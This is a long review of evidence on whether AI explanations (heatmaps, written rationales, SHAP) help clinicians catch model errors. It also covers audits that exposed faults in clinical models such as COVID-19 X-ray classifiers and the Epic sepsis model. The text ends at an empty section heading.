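Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere compared two types of visual explanation in a 2024 trial with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system that was right about six and wrong about two. About half of the physicians saw a box around the area that supposedly supported the advice, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Three expert radiologists made the explanations by hand, so the trial tested how people respond to plausible-looking explanations without the noise that an actual explanation method would add.

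| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was low with both types of explanation, and the difference between them was not significant. A rough 95% interval, which ignores that each physician gave several answers, runs from 11 points worse with boxes to six points better. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the trial can't show whether either type was better or worse than none.

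Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. It fits the accuracy figures for right advice, but it is worrying for a safety check, which depends on people taking the time to verify. The physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two types, so asking them would not have revealed the effect.

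Averages can hide large differences between individuals. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images. They did this first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of training images and came from the model's own structure, so it was not post hoc.

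The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, then to 14.3 when explanations were added, but the second drop was not significant. Some participants became less accurate when they saw explanations. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time in both stages. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

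Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often participants relied on the model when its estimate was closer to the truth than their own first guess, and ignored it when it was further away. They did so 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. The study was small, and everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the change. Sonographers also normally take measurements rather than estimate fetal age by eye.

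A larger study found a similar spread. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to the model's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, got worse for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Some of this variation must be chance, since anyone's score changes a little from one set of images to the next. But a hospital can't assume that an explanation with a good average effect will help each of its doctors.

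### Seeing the model's answer first

A clinician can diagnose the patient before looking at the model's answer, or can see the answer from the start. Seeing it first may save time, but it can also anchor the clinician's judgement, so that they weigh later evidence against the model's answer instead of on its own merits.

Xu and colleagues tested both orders. Half of their participants made a diagnosis, saw the model's output, and then made a final diagnosis. The others saw the output from the start, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the output hidden. By the end, both groups had seen the same information and made two decisions.

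The detailed results in the preprint are weaker than its abstract, which states that seeing the model first led to worse outcomes when the model was wrong. Final accuracy over all cases did not differ significantly between the orders. The difference was 0.5 points for lay people (interval −1.7 to 2.6) and −2.0 points for physicians (interval −9.1 to 5.0). The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher when they saw the model first, but this was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw written rationales. Columbia DBMI also reports particularly strong deference in that group in the published version. The 19-point increase needs confirmation, because a physician could easily be classed as deferential in this experiment.

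Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's. This seems sensible because it at least leaves a record of the clinician's own view and makes any disagreement visible, but it probably isn't enough by itself. Khanna and colleagues had every student write down an estimate before seeing the advice, and the rationales still made wrong advice more harmful. The physicians in the Johns Hopkins trial opened the X-ray before the advice appeared, and only about a quarter got the diagnosis right when the advice was wrong.

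There is also a possible drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect if they arrived later. The two findings may both arise because doctors who have already made up their minds are harder to influence. This would protect them from the model's mistakes but also make them less likely to accept its correct suggestions.

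### Why the results differ

Three of the experiments allow a direct comparison between people who saw an explanation and people who saw the same kind of prediction without one. These are the differences in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Study and participants | Explanation | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, hospital clinicians | Heatmap | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Heatmap | +0.9 | −0.7 |
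| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Written rationale | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Khanna and colleagues, medical students | Written rationale | +6.3 | −4.9 |

The type of explanation seems to account for much of the disagreement. Heatmaps had small effects in both directions, perhaps because many people ignore them or don't know how to read them. Written rationales had larger effects, and their direction depended on whether the model was right.

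Written rationales improved overall accuracy in the studies by Spitzer and colleagues and by Khanna and colleagues, and among lay people in the study by Xu and colleagues, so Spitzer and colleagues' result is not an exception. None of the three studies found that rationales made people better at rejecting wrong predictions. The rationales made lay people and students worse at it, and made little difference for radiologists.

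The radiologists averaged nearly 14 years' experience and had the case and the scan in front of them, so they could check each step of the reasoning against what they saw. The contrast between conditions was also smaller than in the other studies, because the "standard" answer averaged 63 words and often included some reasoning. With about 25 radiologists per group and four or five wrong diagnoses each, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

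Expertise alone doesn't explain these results. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, the students who knew most and were suitably unsure of their answers gained only 3.6 points from rationales when the advice was right, and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. Weak but confident students benefited most. This seems to contradict the finding by Xu and colleagues that the more experienced group lost least. A likely reason for the difference is that wrong advice most harms people who would have been right without the model, which describes the strong students but not the primary care physicians, whose accuracy was 11.5%.

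*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that clinical experts relied far too much on the model when it gave only written explanations, although such explanations could help when combined with heatmaps. Explanations were most useful when right advice came with a correct explanation and wrong advice with an incorrect one. A clinician can then treat a bad explanation as a warning. Language models tend to undermine this by writing a plausible explanation for whatever answer they have given.

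Whether an explanation helps also depends on the kind of error. Amann and colleagues expected explanations to help mostly with systematic errors. Only the Michigan trial tested a systematic error, and its heatmaps helped little if at all. The errors in the other experiments were mostly scattered across individual cases, where an explanation is less likely to show anything unusual.

### Feature attributions for tabular models

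None of these trials used SHAP or LIME with a tabular risk model. That is the kind of explanation hospitals are most likely to see with a sepsis or readmission score, so the trial results may not apply to those scores. If Cinà and colleagues are right that named inputs are easier to judge than pixels, attribution charts should expose errors better than heatmaps.

The closest test is *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, in which clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Without a recommendation, they chose correctly 35.7% of the time. Accuracy fell significantly, to 26.2%, when they received a wrong recommendation with an explanation based on the patient's features. Correct recommendations made no detectable difference to accuracy, whatever the explanation.

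This is moderate evidence against the argument of Cinà and colleagues. The 9.5-point drop is relative to clinicians who saw no recommendation, so the wrong recommendation itself could have caused some or all of it. The other types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another or from the baseline, which suggests that naming the patient's features made wrong advice more persuasive. A direct comparison with the same wrong advice and no explanation would be more convincing.

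Other trials come close to testing explanations as a safety check but include no wrong predictions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) showed some of their 121 clinicians a bar chart, much like a SHAP chart, of how much redness, pus, swollen tonsils and the look of the tongue contributed to a prediction. But the researchers wrote the predictions themselves and made every one correct, so the clinicians had no errors to catch. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* also used only accurate advice. Such trials can show that explanations make people follow good advice, but a safety check must also help them reject bad advice.

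In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, using tables and graphs like those in hospital records. Sometimes they also saw a recommended dose, either alone or with the importance of each input. The tabular task was realistic, but a change in dose shows only that the recommendation influenced the doctor, not that the new dose was better, because intensive care often has no agreed right dose. Nicolson and colleagues note that the doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

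A trial of about 120 doctors could fill this gap. Suppose doctors reject 30% of a risk model's wrong predictions without an explanation and 45% with SHAP. With about 60 doctors in each group, each judging five wrong predictions, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference, allowing for some correlation between answers from the same doctor. The doctors would also need to judge correct predictions, to check whether SHAP made them reject more of those too.

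A student thesis by Orlowska tested SHAP with wrong predictions. Clinicians decided whether to admit or discharge COVID-19 patients with the help of SHAP, a small decision tree or a readable model. They followed the predictions 86% of the time, although only half of the predictions were correct. Even if they followed every correct prediction, they also followed 72% of the wrong ones. The thesis compared the explanations only with one another, so the clinicians might have followed predictions without explanations just as often.

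The SHAP experiment in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* instead measured whether 63 surgeons and physicians accepted the advice. Acceptance is easier to measure than error-catching, but it rises when clinicians accept wrong advice as well as when they accept right advice.

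## Studies of clinicians' trust and acceptance

Most user studies of clinical explanations have not measured whether people catch a model's errors. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) examined 82 studies in which people used explanations of real models. About 30 measured trust, and 23 measured how well people did the task. The studies averaged 34.5 participants, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer.

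Nicolson and colleagues define trust as an attitude, the belief that the model will help in a situation where something could go wrong, and reliance as a behaviour, the extent to which the model changes what someone decides. Acceptance is a form of reliance, and researchers usually measure it by how often clinicians follow a recommendation or how far they shift their decisions towards it.

Suppose doctors see 100 predictions from a sepsis model, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, and a hospital tries two kinds of explanation:

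| | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 64% |
| Explanation A | 64 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78% |
| Explanation B | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78% |

Both explanations raise acceptance by the same amount, but explanation A nearly doubles the number of wrong predictions doctors follow, while explanation B helps doctors reject them. Measuring only acceptance would not reveal this difference. Too little acceptance also does harm, since doctors without an explanation ignore 24 correct predictions.

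### The blood product study

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* is one of the few acceptance studies to use SHAP with practising doctors. The 63 surgeons and physicians had all prescribed blood products before operations. They decided on each case, saw the software's advice and then decided again. The advice came as a result alone, a result with SHAP, or a result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. Each format had six cases, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one format.

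They measured acceptance as the weight of advice, which is how far a doctor moved from the first decision towards the software's. If a doctor plans to order two units of blood, the software recommends six and the doctor settles on four, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The averages were:

| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
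|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (weight of advice) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust questionnaire | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Trust rose by more than one standard deviation in total, which is large for a change in presentation. The rise in satisfaction is harder to interpret, because the questionnaire is about explanations and the first format had none.

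Neither the abstract nor the supplementary tables report whether any of the advice was wrong, or how accurate the doctors' decisions were. The study is therefore evidence that explanations persuade doctors, but not that explanations make decisions safer. If the right order in the example above had been two units and not six, raising the weight of advice from 0.50 to 0.73 would have moved the order from four units to about five, further from the right amount.

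The clinical explanation had the largest effect on the most senior doctors. With the result alone, faculty members had a weight of advice of 0.34, compared with 0.51 for residents, who are still in training. With the clinical explanation, both groups reached 0.73. This is an improvement if the senior doctors had been rejecting sound advice, but it might also mean that a hospital loses its most sceptical reviewers.

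Trust and acceptance did not always rise together. Among doctors in surgical departments, trust rose from 25.1 to 30.9, about as much as in the whole group, but acceptance rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which was not statistically significant. Across all the doctors, trust, satisfaction and usability correlated with acceptance, but a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

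The doctors' average agreement that the software had "too much inconsistency" also fell when it came with explanations, from 2.49 to 1.84 on a five-point scale. Explaining a prediction does not make the model more consistent, so probably only the doctors' impression of the software improved.

Some of the benefit of the clinical explanation may come from its use of text. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested explanations on members of the public and medical students. Participants trusted another attribution method more than SHAP, but this seemed to be mainly because they preferred text to charts.

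### Interviews about conflicting explanations

Post hoc methods often explain the same prediction differently. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians what they would do when this happens. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, for 45 to 60 minutes each, about software that warns staff up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs are likely to trigger the hospital's early warning system.

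Each clinician saw two real cases in which the model had correctly predicted that the patient would deteriorate. For each case, two explanation methods each listed three main factors. In the first case, one method's top factor was the vital sign that triggered the alarm, while the other left it out. In the second, both included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 said they would use an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Six put more weight on accurate predictions than on accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Three participants pointed out that different explanations could lead to the same decision, though three also warned that ambiguous factors could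 confuse them.

This is a reasonable way to treat an alert, because the next step is to examine the patient, which is a better check than either explanation. It would be riskier with advice that is harder for staff to check. One senior doctor trusted the software to list the patients who needed attention first, but not to choose a drug or a dose.

In practice, clinicians don't know whether an alert is accurate when they see it, and the explanation is supposed to help them find out. Both predictions in Rahman and colleagues' study were correct, so the interviews could not show whether conflicting explanations would make clinicians suspicious of a wrong one. The researchers chose correct predictions deliberately, partly to see whether clinicians would reject good advice because of a poor explanation. They recommend that later studies include predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect.

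Twelve clinicians said they trusted the software more when it agreed with their own thinking. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". The data scientists in the survey by Krishna and colleagues often chose between explanations in the same way. Choosing this way favours whichever explanation makes the model look sensible.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians have seen it perform well. The participants were mostly predicting their own behaviour, since 11 had used decision support software without AI and the other three had used no decision support software at all. If they are right, this is a problem for monitoring, because staff would pay least attention to explanations after years of good performance, which may be when a change in patients or laboratory equipment makes the model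 unreliable.

### Reviews of explanations and trust

Rosenbacke (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, searched for studies published up to March 2023 and found only ten that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no clear effect in three, and could increase or decrease it in the other two, depending on the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

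A count of five out of ten does not show how large the effect is, and the studies differ too much to average. One had two participants, another had 295, and a third did not report the number. Some used questionnaires and others interviews, and one treated radiologists' confidence in their own diagnoses as a measure of trust. The Taiwanese study of 295 physicians found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more willing to use them. This link is between two opinions and could arise because people who already like a system also judge it easier to understand.

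Two of the studies are more informative about safety. In one, 41 physicians and pharmacists reviewed chemotherapy recommendations. They were more inclined to accept those that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Explanation A in the sepsis example follows the same pattern. In an earlier study by the same team, explanations failed because some clinicians skipped them, as they were long, slow to read or seemed redundant, while others misunderstood them or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought.

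Rosenbacke notes that none of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would have been appropriate, so it is unclear whether the five increases in trust were improvements. If higher trust counts as success, an explanation that rightly lowered trust in a bad model would count as a failure.

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) report an average correlation of 0.20 between explainability and trust across 90 studies in many fields, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.22. A correlation of that size means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The interval is narrow because there were so many studies, but it describes only the average, and results in a particular hospital could be quite different.

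Trust did not rise in the experiment by Nicolson and colleagues. After the ten clinicians saw explanations, their average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and their agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1. Neither change was significant. Their confidence in their own estimates rose significantly, though only from 3.33 to 3.39, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

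### Explanations and accuracy across fields

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines experiments from 33 studies in medicine and other fields. The experiments measured accuracy instead of trust, and participants chose between set answers. Effect sizes are differences in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation between participants. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of five points.

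| Comparison | Participants | Effect (95% interval) | Variation not due to chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| Prediction and explanation, against prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

Most of the gain in the first row comes from the prediction, although results like this make explanations look valuable. The explanation adds 0.09, or slightly less than one percentage point in the example.

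Even this effect may be an overestimate. It was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. Excluding the high-risk studies reduced the overall effect to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15). By type of explanation, the effect was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the prediction. The differences between types were not significant.

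The average effect is small, but effects vary widely between comparisons. A rough calculation from the published interval and I², treating all 68 comparisons as equally precise, suggests that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.5. Most of this variation came from five unusual comparisons. Without them, I² fell to 15% and the average barely changed. Explanations therefore seem to make little difference to accuracy in most cases and to clearly help or harm in a few.

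Accuracy is a better indicator of safety than trust, but average accuracy can still hide a failure to catch errors, as it did with written rationales. Haag could not test whether the effect depended on how often the model was right, because too few studies reported the necessary figures or varied enough. The meta-analysis therefore can't show whether explanations help people catch mistakes.

### What self-reports and interviews can show

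Clinicians can report accurately that a chart is confusing, an alert arrives too late or nobody has time to read a paragraph. These are safety problems, because an explanation can't warn staff who ignore it. Six of the Australian clinicians wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased, and ten wanted trends in vital signs instead of single readings. A developer could act on such requests without running an experiment.

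People cannot always tell whether an explanation has improved their decisions. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, staff who treat heart disease strongly supported SHAP, and many said that its explanations matched their clinical experience. One clinician was pleased to see a blood marker of heart failure ranked first because it "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", though most found the SHAP chart intuitive after a short explanation. Their approval shows that they found the charts plausible, but charts from a faulty model can also seem plausible.

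*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the presence of an explanation increased trust even when its content was random. If that happens with clinical models, a high trust score may be unrelated to what the explanation contains.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people planning nurses' shifts with AI advice. The participants valued the explanations, and four linked them to greater trust or willingness to act on the advice. But explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. The explanations drew their gaze away from the shift plan, which they needed to look at to check the advice. The researchers conclude that the explanations replaced checking instead of supporting it. A doctor might similarly read a SHAP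 chart instead of the patient's notes, though scheduling is a very different task from judging a patient's risk.

Self-reports can provide some evidence about performance. In the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, participants whose estimates had improved tended to rate the explanations as helpful. The correlation between helpfulness and the change in error was −0.74, but with only ten people the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.93 to −0.21.

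Researchers could learn much more about safety from a trust study if they included some wrong predictions, asked clinicians to rate their trust in every prediction, and calculated an AUC for how well the ratings separate right predictions from wrong ones. An explanation that helped clinicians recognise errors would increase the AUC, while one that only made them more trusting would raise all the ratings and leave the AUC about the same.

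## Faults found and missed in real clinical models

The strongest argument for using explanations in an audit is that performance tests don't show what a model relies on. A model that detects the patient's posture instead of the disease will pass at two hospitals if both X-ray their sickest patients in bed, but it may fail at a third. An auditor who learns that the model relies on posture can object before that happens.

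### COVID-19 X-rays

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) provides the best evidence for this argument. Early in the pandemic, several groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays, but many had taken their positive and negative X-rays from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues built models the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and about 112,000 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

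An ordinary performance test gave the first sign of a problem, when the models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models did not reduce the loss, and it remained when the researchers counted as positive only the X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

The researchers then used heatmaps to see what the models had learned. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. As a second kind of explanation, the researchers trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive and positive ones as negative. These networks changed the lungs, but also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

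To confirm these leads, the researchers edited the X-rays, swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The new marker raised the model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. In the positive image, the swap divided the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four raised the negative image's prediction more than the marker did. They also moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive X-rays, which multiplied the odds by about 700.

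The researchers used the explanations to decide what to edit. This helped only modestly with the side markers, since an auditor could have guessed from how the data were assembled that markers would differ, and the Spanish test had already shown that the models were unreliable. The explanations were more useful for the shoulders. Positive and negative X-rays also differed in positioning in the Spanish data, so a model that relied on positioning could keep some of its accuracy there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease, and that testing at other hospitals may not be enough to expose such models.

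Later work has looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each test for one kind of difference between positive and negative X-rays. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. A heatmap would probably not reveal these differences because, like the blur in the tests with planted signals, they affect the whole image.

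However, a detector for sharpness does not check side markers or shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their positive Spanish X-rays from BIMCV, one of the three clean collections. The models they trained on those X-rays, with negative ones from another Spanish collection, also performed badly on outside data.

### Skin-image classifiers

Heatmaps are even less suitable for photographs of skin, because colour, texture and pattern overlap. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers, including two smartphone apps. A generative network made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier judged to be melanoma and one it judged harmless. The differences between the versions showed what could change the classifier's output. Two dermatologists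 independently reviewed thousands of these pairs and described the differences in their own words.

In most pairs, the mole was darker in one version than in the other. Four of the five classifiers treated darker moles as more suspicious, as dermatologists do. The fifth, ModelDerm, did the opposite on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs. Some classifiers also responded to features of the surrounding skin, such as hair, texture and a pink tint. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that an association between hair and melanoma was a mistake developers could correct once an audit exposed it.

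The researchers could confirm only the pink tint by direct editing, because they had no reliable way to add or remove most of the other features one at a time. They shifted the colour of 20,260 images and reran the classifiers. Making the images pinker lowered one classifier's melanoma scores and raised another's, as the counterfactual pairs had suggested. However, the pairs were a poor guide to the size of the effect. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for one classifier, in 42% of its pairs, but a different classifier's scores changed most when the researchers altered the colour.

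The versions that the classifiers judged to be melanoma often had darker surrounding skin, so the classifiers may respond to skin tone, lighting or both. The generative network can change both at once, so comparing the image pairs cannot separate their effects. A hospital could investigate by comparing error rates across skin tones.

Performance tests had also revealed a problem, as none of the five classifiers did well on the only test set known to be separate from all their training data. The explanations helped identify possible reasons, but they required ten generative networks and a great deal of dermatologists' time. A developer might find that worthwhile, but few hospitals could do it for every product they buy. The audit later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

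A cheaper method has since found a similar weakness. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes a program that reads a description of how a hospital plans to use a model, chooses realistic changes to the images and measures their effect on performance. The researchers told it that rural clinics would use a melanoma classifier with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness cut the classifier's sensitivity from 59% to 47%, so it missed 12 more of every 100 melanomas. DeGrave and colleagues had noticed that darker images influenced a similar classifier, but they did not measure how many more cancers it would miss as a result.

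### Asthma and pneumonia

The discovery of the most famous fault in a clinical model is often, and rightly, described as a success for explainable AI, but nobody used a post hoc explanation to find the fault. Caruana, Lou and colleagues give the history in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another team on the project was testing a method that produces readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

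The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to send asthmatic patients home would have denied them the intensive care that had kept their death rate low. As with the X-ray machine at Mount Sinai, testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger.

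The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

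In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a generalised additive model that allowed a few pairs of inputs to interact. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846, and people could read it as a set of graphs. The asthma graph showed the same pattern as before. Other graphs showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. An expert could delete or redraw a misleading graph.

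A post hoc method might have exposed the asthma pattern too. Asthma was a named yes-or-no input, and a partial dependence plot would probably have shown the predicted risk falling when it changed from no to yes. However, an auditor who found the pattern in a neural network could not correct it by redrawing a graph. The auditor also still would not know what else the network had learned, which was the concern that stopped the original project.

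Whether the pattern counts as a fault also depends on the model's purpose. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the original pneumonia model good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. In the same lecture, he advises being suspicious of sudden jumps in risk at round numbers, which almost always come from human decisions or policies. An auditor can look for such jumps without knowing much about the disease.

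### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others published a test of the model at the University of Michigan in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The model's AUC was 0.63, and at the hospital's alert threshold it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. The researchers found this by comparing the model's scores with what happened to the patients, without needing post hoc explanations.

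The model was a logistic regression, which is simple enough to inspect, but hospitals could not inspect it because it was proprietary. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which often means that a doctor already suspects an infection. An attribution chart might have drawn an auditor's attention to this input, but a clinician might equally have found it reassuring, since sepsis is treated with antibiotics. In either case, the chart would not have shown how many patients the model missed.

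Other hospitals also reported poor results. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model in two county emergency departments. Epic had meanwhile released a second version in 2022, a boosted-tree model that hospitals can adjust using their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

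| Health system | AUC | Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version's AUC in the same study ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the new model is clearly better, although it is harder to read. Thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one can't safely copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

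The results may also somewhat overstate the model's performance. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a test for infection. Doctors were receiving the model's alerts during the study, so an alert could prompt them to place those orders and help create the case it had predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced.

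The model's measured performance also depends on which scores are counted. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, but most studies use only the highest score before sepsis begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 31,951 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.86 using the highest score but 0.62 using every prediction. The second figure is closer to the situation of a nurse who sees one alert. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

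### Race in medical images

Explanations can also fail when researchers know a model has detected something and want to learn what it is. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which most radiologists believe cannot be seen in a scan. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and it remained high for X-rays from other hospitals.

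The researchers tried to find out how the networks predicted race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and models that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. The networks still performed well on X-rays so heavily filtered that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image.

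The researchers describe their heatmap experiments as "non-contributory". No region consistently accounted for the predictions, and they could not identify a visible feature that indicated race. When they covered the highlighted regions, performance fell, but the AUC was still at least 0.67. The drop suggests that those regions contained some of the information about race, though covering parts of an image can also reduce a network's performance simply because the altered image is unlike those it was trained on.

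A network trained to find disease could also use race without anyone noticing, although predicting race is not itself a fault in a diagnostic model. A heatmap over the lungs would look the same whether the network had used signs of disease, race or both. The study did not measure any new racial differences in diagnosis, but it cites earlier research which found that chest X-ray models were more likely to label Black patients wrongly as healthy. Gichoya and colleagues recommend comparing a model's performance between racial groups, which reveals unequal errors even if nobody can explain them.

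Later results are mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not perform well at another institution. They seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups. How well networks predict race may therefore depend on the kind of scan.

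The problem extends to tabular models. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Deleting the race column from a sepsis model's data therefore doesn't guarantee that the model ignores race. Its SHAP chart would list only inputs that belong in a sepsis model, such as heart rate and blood pressure.

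### Monitoring with SHAP values

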